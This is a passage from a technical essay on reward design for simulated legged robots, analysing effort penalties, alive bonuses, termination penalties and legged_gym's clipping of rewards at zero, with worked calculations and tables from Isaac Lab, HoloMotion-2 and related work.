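Ant's effort penalty is large enough for this to happen. If all eight motors run at half strength, the penalty is 0.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 1 per step, which cancels the forward reward for moving at 1 m/s. An Ant that walks more slowly with the same effort earns less than one that rests on its legs with the motors nearly off. The Farama Foundation recommends that people who load a different robot into these environments start with an effort weight of 0 and increase it as needed. Its examples use weights of 0.001 for a version of ANYmal and 0.05 for the smaller Go1, far below Ant's default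 of 0.5.

A user of Isaac Orbit, a robot learning framework, may have had a similar problem. In *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards of tracking linear and angular*, RainJCloude described training a four-legged robot called Solo12 with reward functions written for ANYmal. After several falls, the robot settled into standing still on flat ground, even though it earned reward for following commanded velocities. One reply suggested that the penalty for moving might be too high compared with the task reward, and another asked about the robot's collision settings. The discussion did not establish the cause.

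A robot can also get much of the task reward by standing still if the commanded speed is low. Suppose the reward for following a commanded velocity is exp(−4e²), where e is the error in meters per second. If the command is 1 m/s, a stationary robot gets only 2 percent of the maximum. If the command is 0.3 m/s, it gets 70 percent, and walking perfectly adds the remaining 30 percent. Modest penalties for effort and jerky motion can easily cancel that gain. A robot trained mostly on slow commands may therefore stand still with the same reward weights that would produce walking at higher commanded speeds.

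A designer can tell these causes apart by using the current reward function to score a few seconds of acceptable walking and a few seconds of standing. If walking earns less per step, the penalties are too heavy or the task reward is too weak. Lowering the bonus won't help, because both motions receive it, and may bring back the incentive to fall. If walking earns more per step and the robot still stands, the more likely cause is the bonus it would lose in a fall. The designer can then try a smaller bonus or start training from a policy that can already walk.

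### A small bonus in a current humanoid controller

*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an alive bonus used to train a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, which has to reproduce recorded human motion instead of following a velocity command. Seven exponentiated terms, with weights that add up to 6.5, reward the robot for matching the recording in things like the position, orientation and velocity of its body parts. The alive bonus has a weight of 1. The training code multiplies every term by the step length, 0.02 seconds, so the bonus is worth 0.02 per step. Over a full 500-step episode, the robot can earn up to 65 points for tracking and 10 for staying up.

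The bonus is therefore at most 13 percent of the positive reward for perfect tracking. When the MuJoCo Humanoid walks at 1 m/s, its bonus is 80 percent of its positive reward.

In HoloMotion-2, a robot also can no longer safely collect the bonus by standing still. An episode terminates when any of 14 tracked body parts is more than 0.5 meters from its position in the recorded motion. If the recorded motion moves away at 1 m/s, a robot that stands still loses the rest of its reward after about half a second. Standing now has a high probability of termination in the inequality, so the bonus favors walking to keep up with the recording.

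But the bonus is too small to guarantee a positive total. Liu and colleagues also penalize abrupt changes in the motor commands and joints that move past their soft limits. Exceeding those limits by a combined 0.1 radians is enough to cancel the bonus, and so is changing the commands for all 29 joints by about 0.6 each, in the controller's normalized units, between steps. A robot that does either while tracking poorly can therefore have a net-negative reward. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by starting reinforcement learning from a policy already trained to imitate the motions, so the tracking terms should be well above zero from the beginning.

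## Charging for the fall: termination penalties in Isaac Lab and elsewhere

An alive bonus penalizes falling indirectly, because a fallen robot stops receiving it. A designer can also penalize falling directly, with one negative reward on the step when the robot falls. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots in simulation, has a ready-made term for this. Its settings for the Unitree H1 humanoid give the term a weight of −200, compared with 1 for following the commanded velocity, but each fall subtracts only 4 points in training. Whether that is enough to discourage falling depends on how fast the robot loses reward while it is upright.

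### From a weight of −200 to a penalty of 4

Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* defines the term, is_terminated, in one line. The term equals 1 on a step when the robot falls or reaches another terminal state, and 0 on every other step, including a time-out. A variant lets the designer choose which terminal conditions count and adds them up, so a robot that triggers two on the same step receives twice the penalty.

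The penalty excludes time-outs only if the designer has labelled the time limit as a time-out. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*, every condition that can end an episode has a time_out flag, which is off by default. If the designer leaves it off for the time limit, a robot that walks for the whole episode receives the same penalty as one that falls.

Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a Korean page that reproduces the H1 settings, lists the −200 termination penalty alongside two tracking terms, one for velocity and one for turning. Each tracking term has a weight of 1 and a maximum value of 1. The page also lists a small reward for lifting the feet and penalties for sliding feet, bent hips and the like.

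Isaac Lab multiplies every weight by the length of a policy step. According to Isaac Lab's *Hydra Configuration System*, the simulator for these walking tasks advances 0.005 seconds at a time and the policy acts on every fourth advance, so a policy step lasts 0.02 seconds. The penalty for a fall is therefore 200 × 0.02 = 4, and the reward for perfect tracking is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 per step, so one fall cancels the reward from two seconds of perfect tracking.

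A training log in Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* confirms this. At iteration 15 of 3,000, every H1 episode ended in a fall, and the logged termination penalty was −0.2. Isaac Lab divides each term's total by the maximum episode length, 20 seconds, before logging it, so the actual penalty was −0.2 × 20 = −4. Without the multiplication by 0.02, the logged value would have been −10. The other terms, converted the same way, add up to −1.33, which brings the total to −5.33, close to the logged mean reward of −5.35.

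### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the robot nets r per step while it is upright and receives a penalty K when it falls. Falling now returns −K. Falling n steps later returns

r(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) − γ^n K.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from staying up for those n steps:

(1 − γ^n)(K + r/(1 − γ)).

The first factor is always positive, so staying up is better whenever

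r > −(1 − γ)K.

The number of steps has dropped out. The threshold is the same for a robot that can stay up for a tenth of a second and for one that can stay up forever. For H1, with K = 4 and γ = 0.99, it is −0.04 per step. (Counting the ordinary reward on the step of the fall moves it only to −0.0404.)

The H1 in Arm's log was inside this limit. Its episodes lasted 61 steps on average and lost about 1.35 points apart from the termination penalty, or 0.022 per step. At that rate, staying up indefinitely is worth −2.2, which is better than the −4 for a fall with the termination penalty but worse than the 0 for a fall without it. The per-step penalties outweighed the positive terms almost four to one, so doubling them would raise the loss from the same clumsy motion to 0.051 per step, and the robot would again do better to fall, even with the termination penalty.

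At iteration 50, most of Arm's robots still fell frequently, but by iteration 1,350 most walked well over rough ground. Arm did not train any without the termination penalty, so the run doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

A termination penalty also helps the skilled robot from the first section, which did best to fall after a bad stumble because recovery would take too long. Staying up was worth 3γ^n − 1, which is always above −1, so a penalty of 1 is enough to make recovery worthwhile, however long it takes.

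The required penalty grows quickly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 4 is enough only if the robot's total reward per step stays above −0.004. If a designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to give future rewards more weight, the termination penalty has to increase tenfold to keep the same threshold.

The size of the termination penalty also depends on the control rate. The *Rewards* documentation for mjlab, another robot-learning framework, describes the same termination term and the same scaling by step length, which is meant to keep a task's total reward the same at 50 steps per second as at 200. This works for rewards given on every step, because four times as many steps each contribute a quarter as much. But the termination penalty is given only once, so a weight of −200 produces a penalty of 4 at 50 steps per second and 1 at 200.

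If γ stays at 0.99 per step, the threshold relative to the other rewards doesn't change, because both shrink by the same factor. But the robot looks only a quarter as far ahead in seconds. If the designer corrects for this by raising γ to about 0.9975, the termination penalty can offset only a quarter as much loss per second as before. Restoring the original offset would take a weight of −800.

### The same objective as an alive bonus

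A termination penalty of K ranks policies exactly as an alive bonus of (1 − γ)K per surviving step does. To see why, take an episode in which the robot falls on step T, and let R be the discounted sum of its other rewards. With the penalty, the return is

R − γ^(T−1) K.

Now remove the penalty and give the robot (1 − γ)K on each of the T − 1 steps before the fall. By the formula for a constant reward, these bonuses add up to

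(1 − γ)K × (1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ) = K − γ^(T−1) K.

The return with the bonus is therefore R + K − γ^(T−1) K, which is K more than the return with the penalty. If the robot never falls, the penalty contributes nothing and the bonuses add up to K, so the difference is still K. Because the difference is the same for every episode, the bonus and the penalty rank policies the same way. For H1, the penalty of 4 is equivalent to an alive bonus of 0.04 per step.

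This is a special case of potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an episode, the potential added at each step cancels the one subtracted at the next, leaving only the starting potential, which the policy can't affect.

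The termination penalty becomes a bonus if Φ is −K while the robot is up and 0 after a fall. Each step the robot stays up then gains −γK + K = (1 − γ)K, which is the alive bonus. The step on which it falls gains 0 + K, which cancels the penalty.

Φ must be 0 after the fall because a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change which policy is best, as Grześ showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If Φ were also −K after the fall, the falling step would gain only (1 − γ)K. The robot would then face both the termination penalty and an alive bonus, which would give it a stronger incentive to stay up than the designer intended.

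The proof requires bootstrapping at time-outs because it treats a robot that is still walking then as one that never falls. mjlab bootstraps at time-outs by default but has a setting for tasks that end at the time limit, where the penalty and the bonus are not equivalent. A robot that dives on the last step of such a task, like Pardo and colleagues' Hopper in its "photo finish", loses no future bonus but still incurs the full termination penalty. The equivalence also fails without discounting, because the bonus (1 − γ)K is then zero.

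### Why a large penalty can also favor standing still

Because the two are equivalent, a termination penalty can keep a robot standing still just as an alive bonus can. In the earlier model, where standing is perfectly safe, walking was better when its extra reward per step, g, exceeded the probability of a fall, h, times the future reward lost by falling. The penalty adds K to that loss. If standing earns q per step, the condition becomes

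g > h(K + γq/(1 − γ)).

Take an H1 with a command to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, and ignore every term except tracking and the termination penalty. A robot that stands still gets 2 percent of the velocity reward but all of the turning reward, because it is correctly not turning. That makes q about 0.0204 per step, and perfect walking adds about 0.0196. The penalty then determines how long the robot has to walk between falls for walking to beat standing:

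| Weight of is_terminated | Penalty per fall | Average time between falls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 s |
| −200 | 4 | 6 s |
| −1,000 | 20 | 22 s |

With a weight of −1,000, the robot would have to stay up for longer than a 20-second episode on average. But standing is also risky early in training, when the robots in Arm's log fell after 1.2 seconds on average. If standing is as risky as walking, the termination penalty does not favor it. The penalty could favor standing later, if the robot learns to balance before it learns to walk.

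### What still differs in training

Equivalent objectives can still differ in how easy they are to train on. PPO adjusts the policy using the critic's errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measure how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic estimated. If the critic's estimates are exactly K higher with the bonus than with the penalty, these errors are identical on every step, including the fall. Any difference in learning therefore comes from how the critic learns those estimates.

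A new critic typically outputs values near zero. With the bonus, it has to learn that a safe H1 is worth 4 points more than it would be from its other rewards alone. Until it does, almost every surviving step looks better than expected, whether or not the action was good. With the penalty, safe states need no such correction, but the critic has to learn a sharp drop in value just before a fall.

The penalty is also sparse. Arm's setup collects 98,304 steps before every update, 24 from each of 4,096 robots. That batch includes about 1,600 falls when the robots fall every 61 steps, but only about 100 when they fall every 1,000 steps. A single fall changes the reward in a 24-step sample by 4 points, while perfect tracking over 24 steps earns only 0.96. The rewards in short samples therefore vary much more with the penalty than with the bonus, even though complete returns differ only by a constant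 and so have the same variance.

Very large penalties can weaken the signal from everything else, including how well the robot follows its command. RSL-RL, the learning library that Arm used, normalizes its estimates of how good each action was. By default it does this across all the data in an update, according to documentation from its developer, Legged Robotics. Normalizing divides the estimates by their spread, and a few falls with a huge penalty make that spread much larger.

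### A car that crashed to stop its losses

A simulated car can learn to crash for the same reason. *Reward Redesign*, a project page about training a car to drive in traffic on a ring road, describes a reward consisting only of penalties for the wrong speed, the wrong spacing and abrupt acceleration. At first, the traffic simulator, SUMO, overrode unsafe commands. When the developer turned this off so that the car's own commands would take effect, the car began to crash.

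The car lost about 0.5 points per step, or 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps, while the collision penalty was only 1 point. It avoided about 2,400 points of losses by crashing at step 100. *Reward Redesign* concludes that no fixed collision penalty can solve this robustly, because the penalty needed depends on episode length and reward scale.

That is too pessimistic when the learner discounts future rewards. By the threshold above, a loss of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 requires a penalty of 50, however long the episode is. The scale of the rewards is the harder problem. In the project's example with four vehicles, the worst possible loss is 8.76 per step, so a penalty that always works would have to be 876, about 18 times what the car's usual losses require.

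To fix this, the project replaced the cost J with a reward of (J_max − J)/J_max, where J_max is the largest possible cost. The reward is 1 for perfect driving and 0 for the worst driving or a collision. Apart from the change of scale, this is the original cost with an alive bonus of J_max per step. At γ = 0.99, that bonus is equivalent to the collision penalty of 876. The new reward removes the need to choose a penalty by hand, but it builds in the largest penalty that could be necessary, which may make the car too cautious.

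### Comparing penalties and bonuses

The table assumes γ = 0.99 throughout and expresses each penalty or bonus as a single penalty, so that different projects can be compared. It includes two humanoids from the previous section and a small balancing task from Isaac Lab's *Creating a Direct Workflow RL Environment*, in which a cart keeps a pole upright.

| System | What the designers apply | Equivalent single penalty | Full task reward per step |
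|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-road car | Penalty of 1 | 1 | None (costs only) |
| HoloMotion-2 humanoid (2026) | Bonus of 0.02 per step | 2 | 0.13 |
| Isaac Lab H1 | Penalty of 4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Isaac Lab cart and pole | Bonus of 1 per step, penalty of 2 | 102 | None apart from the bonus |
| MuJoCo Humanoid at 1 m/s | Bonus of 5 per step | 500 | 1.25 |

The equivalent penalty is worth about 15 steps of full task reward for HoloMotion-2, 100 for H1 and 400 for the MuJoCo Humanoid. HoloMotion-2 can use a smaller penalty because it starts from a pretrained policy. For the cart and pole, the explicit penalty of 2 hardly matters, since the alive bonus already works like a penalty of 100.

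Some designers avoid the problem by keeping the total reward non-negative. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped with two non-negative terms, both for following the commanded velocity. A fall can't raise the return under that reward, so it needs no termination penalty. Their simulated two-legged walker also had a non-negative reward, which included a constant 1/6 per step. If a fall ended the walker's episodes, losing that constant would be equivalent to a penalty of about 17. But its episodes run for a fixed time, so the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the walker learned to drag its torso along the ground.

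### When the penalty is far away

Discounting weakens the effect of a termination penalty on actions that lead to a fall only much later. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per second, H1's penalty of 4 is discounted to 2.4 at one second before the fall, 1.5 at two seconds and 0.3 at five. If a fast but unstable gait earns more reward now but leads to a fall five seconds later, the penalty does little to discourage it at the start. An equivalent alive bonus has the same weakness, because the robot loses the bonuses only after it falls.

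The robot can also gain by postponing a penalty it can't avoid. This is helpful when the penalty is for falling, because the robot stays up longer, but a penalty for the effort of walking can make it wait. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) gave ANYmal six seconds to reach a target one to five meters away. It rewarded the robot for being near the target only in the last second, but penalized it throughout for things like torque and collisions. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

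Suppose the robot receives 1 point in penalties for the walk if it sets off immediately. If it waits three seconds, or 150 steps, discounting reduces those penalties to 0.99^150, or 0.22 points, measured from the start of the episode. The task reward arrives at the same time either way, so the robot gains by waiting. Rudin and colleagues countered this with a stalling penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot moves at less than 0.1 m/s while more than half a meter from the target. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar term to train a quadruped to run between obstacles.

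The time limit is also part of the navigation task itself. Training became more stable after Rudin and colleagues gave both the policy and the critic the time remaining as an input and removed the bootstrapping they had used for velocity tracking.

### Letting the critic set the penalty

A hand-set termination penalty has to match losses that change as the robot learns. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, uses the critic to set the penalty instead. After a termination, the critic's target is r + γV(s′) − U instead of the usual r. Since U ≥ 0, the target is never higher than it would have been if the episode had continued.

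The deduction depends on two gaps. The first is between the critic's estimates before and after the last step. The second is between its estimate before that step and r/(1 − γ), the discounted return if the last reward repeated forever. With γ = 0.99 and Kobayashi's default setting, U is about an eighth of the sum of the two gaps. Both gaps are zero in a steady state, so an episode that ends in one incurs no deduction.

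If a robot loses 0.01 per step and has a value of −1.0 before and after it falls, the usual target for the fall is −0.01, which makes falling look much better than staying up. Kobayashi's target is −1.0, which removes the advantage. If the impact of the fall makes the last reward −0.05, the second gap grows to 4 and the target drops to about −1.5, so falling looks worse than staying up. The method relies on the critic's estimate for a fallen state, which may be poor because training never continues from there.

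Kobayashi tested this on a double pendulum that balances on a moving cart, using one learner based on PPO and another based on SAC, an algorithm that also rewards varied actions. In one condition the rewards were always positive. In the other, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward to make them negative. The table gives mean scores for 12 runs in MuJoCo, measured with the original positive reward:

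| Value assigned after a fall | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Critic's estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Critic's estimate with deduction | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

With negative rewards and a terminal value of zero, both learners did about as badly as possible. A score of 36 corresponds to about four steps of balancing. Kobayashi's method did far better, although its results varied widely between runs (the score of 6,020 has a standard deviation of 4,172). Using the critic's estimate without a deduction worked fairly well for the SAC-based learner but not for the PPO-based one.

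Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the subtraction continues after the fall, and a terminal value of zero stops it. Kobayashi assumes the best policy is unchanged, and so treats the scores of 36 as failures to find it. The best score in the table averages about 9.36 per step over a full 1,000-step episode, so after the subtraction even excellent balancing loses about 0.64 per step. Falling within four steps is therefore better under that objective, and both learners found that policy. Kobayashi's method works here by changing the objective, not by helping the learner search.

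Kobayashi also reports results for time-outs rather than falls. On a simulated cheetah whose episodes always run for a fixed time, the SAC-based learner scored 433 when time-outs had a value of zero and 693 with Kobayashi's method. Plain bootstrapping scored 709, so the deduction added nothing there.

The method also worked on a physical robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar. It had to swing as high as possible with all its joints moving together, and every reward was negative. An episode terminated if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. With a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as it could. With the critic's plain estimate, it kept overloading them because the reward did not penalize high currents. It learned to swing in a coordinated way while keeping the current down only when the deduction was applied. Each method was tested in three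 training runs.

The deduction in Kobayashi's method depends on the critic's current estimates, so it changes throughout training, and no fixed reward function describes the optimized objective. The designer has to train the robot to find out which behavior the method favors. With a fixed termination penalty, the designer can work this out in advance because the penalty has an exact equivalent in alive bonuses.

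## Clipping the total reward at zero: legged_gym

Alive bonuses and termination penalties work only if the designer makes them large enough. With legged_gym, the training code that ETH Zurich and NVIDIA released with *Learning to Walk in Minutes*, the designer doesn't have to choose a size. If the total reward for a step is negative, the learner receives zero instead, so staying up can never be worth less than having fallen. But the clip also cancels penalties that the designer intended, which can change which gait scores best, even among gaits that never lead to a fall.

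### Nine reward terms and a setting the paper omits

The reward Rudin and colleagues describe for ANYmal has nine terms. The reinforcement learning library MushroomRL has a walking task modelled on theirs for the Unitree A1, a smaller quadruped. The table compares the paper's weights with those in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, which match legged_gym's settings for the A1.

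| Term | Quantity | Weight in the paper | Weight in the A1 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1 | 1 |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−error²/0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | Squared speed | −4 | −2 |
| Roll and pitch | Squared turning rates | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squared accelerations (the paper adds squared velocities) | −0.001 | −0.00000025 |
| Torques | Squared torques | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
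| Action rate | Squared change in the joint targets or the policy's outputs | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Collisions | Number of leg contacts | −0.001 | −1 |
| Feet air time | Seconds in the air minus 0.5, for each foot | 2 | 1 |
| Joint limits | Radians past a soft limit | None | −10 |

The air-time term encourages long steps, and it turns negative when a foot lands after less than half a second in the air. Both versions multiply every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds. The examples below leave that factor out because it scales every total equally and doesn't affect which ones are negative. Without it, perfect tracking is worth 1.5 per time step.

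Some of the paper's weights look implausible. If each of the robot's 12 joints changes speed by 1 radian per second between policy steps, its acceleration is 50 rad/s², and the squares add up to 30,000. The paper's weight turns that into a penalty of 30 points, 20 times the reward for perfect tracking, while the weight in the code gives a penalty of 0.0075. The paper's table may use different units or contain a misprint. Anyone who built the reward from it in standard units would get a negative total reward on almost every step.

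The paper also leaves out a setting in the released code called only_positive_rewards. It is on by default, and the developers wrote in a comment beside it that it "avoids early termination problems". When the setting is on, legged_gym adds up the weighted terms to get a total r, then gives the learner max(0, r). Someone who read only the paper would assume that the robot was maximizing the unclipped sum.

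legged_gym can also charge a termination penalty, which it adds after clipping. If it added the penalty first, the clip would erase most of it, because even a penalty of 4 could only bring that step's total down to zero. The termination weight is zero by default, so the four-legged robots usually pay nothing extra for a fall.

The settings for Cassie, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, turn the clip off and instead give termination a weight of −200, the same 4 points per fall as Isaac Lab's H1. In the paper, Rudin and colleagues mention only one change to Cassie's reward, an extra term for standing on a single foot, which they found necessary for a walking gait. The code contains no explanation for turning the clip off. One possible reason is that a two-legged robot falls very early in each episode at the start of training. With the clip, most of those short episodes would earn almost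 nothing whatever the robot did, while an explicit penalty distinguishes a fall from a near miss.

### Why ending the episode no longer pays

With the clip on, the optimized objective is

G = max(0, r₁) + γ max(0, r₂) + γ² max(0, r₃) + …

None of these terms can be negative, so no state can have a value below zero. The value after a fall is zero, so the clip removes any advantage in ending an episode, whatever the penalty weights and discount factor.

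Clipping also fixes the case in the first section where a skilled robot did best by falling after a bad stumble. With the clip, the n steps of recovery earn zero reward and the walking afterward is worth 2γⁿ, which is always more than zero, so recovering is better than falling however long it takes.

Even with the clip, a robot whose total reward would be negative on every step gets zero whether it stays up for 20 seconds or falls immediately. Small errors in the critic's estimates may then push the policy either way. Any termination penalty breaks the tie, and it doesn't have to be large, because the clipped rewards for staying up can't add up to less than zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide to a newer framework based on legged_gym, suggests termination weights between −1 and −10. At 50 steps per second, these subtract 0.02 to 0.2 points per fall. The smallest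 penalty is worth less than a single step of perfect tracking. Without the clip, it would be far too small to offset steady losses.

Training can also still favor a motion that ends in a fall if the motion earns enough reward. A robot commanded to move at 1 m/s can earn tracking reward by toppling forward at about that speed, as Walker2D did when it had no alive bonus. The clip also reduces the penalty for toppling, because on a step where the robot flails badly, the penalties can at most cancel the positive reward from that step.

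How well the clip works early in training depends on how much the reward varies from step to step. The clumsy robot in the first section lost 0.01 on every step. If it really lost the same amount each time, the clip would give it zero everywhere and no reason to prefer staying up. But a real robot's steps differ. If half of them earn 0.01 and the other half lose 0.03, the average is still −0.01, but after clipping it is +0.005:

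| Clumsy robot | Return if it falls after 10 steps | Return if it stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, −0.01 on average | −0.10 | −1.00 |
| Clipped, constant −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Clipped, alternating +0.01 and −0.03 | about 0.05 | about 0.50 |

The occasional good steps are enough to make staying up worthwhile, and the robot can then improve by having more of them.

In the A1 task, some steps are likely to earn a positive total reward from the start, because the commands are random. A robot that stands still earns an average of about 0.34 out of 1.5 from the two tracking terms, and much more when its commands are close to zero. The policy starts with random noise of standard deviation 1 on each of its 12 outputs. The action-rate penalty for this noise averages 0.01 × 12 × 2 = 0.24, which offsets most of the 0.34 even before the penalties for torques, accelerations and collisions. The average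 total is therefore probably near or below zero at first, but robots with commands close to zero still earn positive rewards, and the clip stops the other robots' losses from outweighing them.

### Penalties below zero are free

Once a step's total reaches zero, further violations don't lower the reward. An A1 that tracks its command perfectly earns 1.5. If one leg segment hits something, it earns 0.5. A second contact brings the total to −0.5, which the clip raises to zero. With all eight thighs and calves in contact, the total is −6.5, but the learner still receives zero, so it gets no immediate signal that two contacts are better than eight.

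The robot can still learn to avoid such steps from what happens later. If it recovers sooner after two contacts than after eight, it returns to positive rewards earlier, and the critic can learn that difference. But the clip removes the direct penalty for the violation, so if two motions are equally good at getting the robot back to walking, the reward doesn't favor the gentler one.

Clipping can make a penalty weaker when the designer increases its weight. At a weight of −1, an otherwise perfect A1 loses 1 point for the first contact and 0.5 for the second. At −2, the first contact takes the total to zero, so the robot loses nothing more for the second. The higher weight gives the robot more reason to avoid contact altogether, but less reason to avoid further contacts after the first. Increasing the penalty beyond 1.5 points per contact has no further effect on this robot.

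Other penalties are subtracted from the same 1.5 points. If heavy torques have already pushed the total below zero, a collision on that step also leaves the clipped reward unchanged. The effect of one weight therefore depends on all the others, and it is greatest when the robot is already doing well.

Adding an alive bonus before the clip makes more penalties count. With a bonus of m, the learner receives max(0, r + m), which equals m + max(−m, r). Penalties now count until the original total, r, reaches −m, and staying up is still never worth less than falling. With m = 1, the A1's second contact lowers the reward by a full point, but a third lowers it by only half a point. A large m can again produce robots that balance and never walk. *Walk These Ways* instead keeps the total from going negative by scaling the task reward by the penalties.

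Clipping the total reward at zero on each step suits tasks that give positive rewards throughout the episode. In the navigation task that Rudin and colleagues published in 2022, every step before the last second had only penalties, apart from a temporary reward for moving toward the target early in training. Clipping those totals would cancel the penalties for torques, collisions and stalling during the first five seconds. The robot would no longer gain by waiting until the last moment to run, but it would also have no incentive to walk gently.

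### How the clip can reverse a ranking

Without clipping, a steady gait that earns 0.4 on every step is better than one that alternates between +1 and −3. Clipping reverses the order because the −3 becomes 0, so the alternating gait averages 0.5 per step. The returns in this table assume γ = 0.99 and episodes that end only if the robot falls.

| Motion | Average per step, plain | Average per step, clipped | Return, plain | Return, clipped |
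|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 40 |
| Alternating +1 and −3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −99 | 50 |
| Immediate fall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alternating gait scores worse than falling when the reward terms are summed without clipping, but best of the three when the total is clipped at zero.

The reason is that max(0, r) is a convex function, which means that its average over several values is never less than its value at their average. If two steps earn a and b, then

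½[max(0, a) + max(0, b)] ≥ max(0, ½(a + b)).

The two sides are equal unless one of a and b is positive and the other is negative, in which case the left side is larger. Making rewards more uneven across steps can therefore raise the clipped return without raising the unclipped one, so the robot can gain by concentrating its violations in a few steps with very low rewards.

Because max(0, r) = r + max(0, −r), clipping adds a bonus to every step with a negative total reward, exactly large enough to bring that reward to zero. The clipped return is therefore the plain return plus the discounted sum of these bonuses. For the alternating gait, the bonus is 3 on every second step, which adds about 149 to a return of −99.

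The same reversal can happen with the A1's actual weights. Take two gaits that track the command perfectly, and ignore every penalty except collisions. In the dragging gait, one calf scrapes the ground on five steps out of ten. In the slamming gait, nine steps are clean, and on the tenth, six leg segments hit the ground at once. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Gait | Plain sum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|
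| Dragging: one contact on five steps | 15 − 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Slamming: six contacts on one step | 15 − 6 = 9 | 13.5 |

The dragging gait scores slightly higher under the plain sum, but the slamming gait scores much higher once the total is clipped, because penalties can only reduce the worst step's reward from 1.5 points to zero. On a physical robot, one hard impact may well do more damage than several light scrapes, so the clip can push the policy toward the gait the designer wants less.

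The exponentiated rewards in the pendulum study had a similar bias toward one large error over many small ones. Their penalty for a further error shrank gradually, whereas the clip leaves the penalty unchanged until the total reward reaches zero and then removes it.

This is also where the clip differs most from an alive bonus or a termination penalty, neither of which changes how robots that never fall rank against each other.

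### Logs that record a different total

The usual training logs don't show this. LeggedGym-Ex adds each weighted term to a running total for the episode before it clips the sum, and MushroomRL also stores the separate terms before clipping. The logged terms therefore add up to the unclipped sum, while the learner trains on the clipped one. For the alternating gait, the logged terms would add up to an average of −1 per step, even though the learner was receiving an average of 0.5.

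A designer watching these logs could see the penalties grow while the mean reward rises, which may happen because the learner is improving the clipped objective rather than because of a bug. Someone tuning weights could also see a large logged collision penalty and overestimate how much collisions affect learning. Most of the collisions may have happened on steps whose total was already below zero, where the penalty doesn't change the clipped reward.

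The mismatch can still help with diagnosis. legged_gym's learning library calculates the mean episode reward it logs from the clipped rewards. If there is no termination penalty, subtracting the sum of the logged reward terms from this mean gives the negative reward that the clip removed. As in Isaac Lab, the logged terms need to be multiplied by 20 first, and both averages should cover the same episodes. A difference near zero means the clip hardly ever applied. It would be simpler to record the share of steps with a negative total, which would take one extra line of code before the clip.

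### Does the clip stop mattering once the robot can walk?

The usual argument for the clip is that it is needed only early in training. An untrained robot's total reward is negative, and the clip keeps it from learning to fall. Once the robot can walk, the total is positive, so max(0, r) equals r and the robot is maximizing the designer's original sum. The clip also limits the effect of outlier steps early in training. If a bad contact in the simulator produces an enormous joint acceleration, the learner receives zero instead of a huge negative reward that could outweigh the rest of the batch.

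This is partly right. If the total reward is well above zero at every step of a gait, and small changes to the policy keep it there, then clipping doesn't alter the reward for any of those changes. PPO improves a policy through small changes, so from that point on it is optimizing the unclipped objective.

But a positive average reward doesn't guarantee that the clip has no effect, because the clip applies to each step separately. The slamming gait averages +0.9 per step before clipping, and the clip still raises its reward on every tenth step. Even when the clip never applies to the current gait, it may change which gait is best, because it raises the return of any gait with negative steps while leaving the return of an all-positive gait unchanged. Whether training finds the new best gait depends on where it starts and how it explores. Since the clip applies from the first update, the policy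 may settle on a slamming gait before it reaches a smooth one.

Even a fully trained robot is likely to have some steps with a negative total. Rudin and colleagues regularly pushed their robots, changing the body's velocity by up to 1 m/s. Just after a 1 m/s sideways push, the velocity term drops from 1 to 0.02. Even if the robot turns perfectly, its total before penalties is then at most 0.52, plus any air-time reward. With the A1's weights, a single leg contact makes the total negative, and any further torque or jerking during that step doesn't lower the clipped reward. The clip therefore penalizes violent motion least while the robot is recovering its balance. This may help the robot stay up, but the motion could be hard on the motors.

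The terrain curriculum also keeps the task difficult. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch starts the next episode on harder ground, with stairs up to 20 centimeters high, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves to easier ground. Robots that complete the hardest level are sent to a random one. Many robots are therefore always training near the limit of their ability, where collisions are common and tracking is poor, much as in the early phase that the clip is supposed to help with.

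Rudin and colleagues took under 20 minutes to train policies for ANYmal that also worked on the physical robot, so the released setup can produce a usable gait. They also reported frequent flaws, such as a dragging leg or a body held too high or too low, and corrected them by tuning the reward weights. The flaws could have come from the weights alone. The paper compares training with and without bootstrapping at time-outs, but not with and without the clip.

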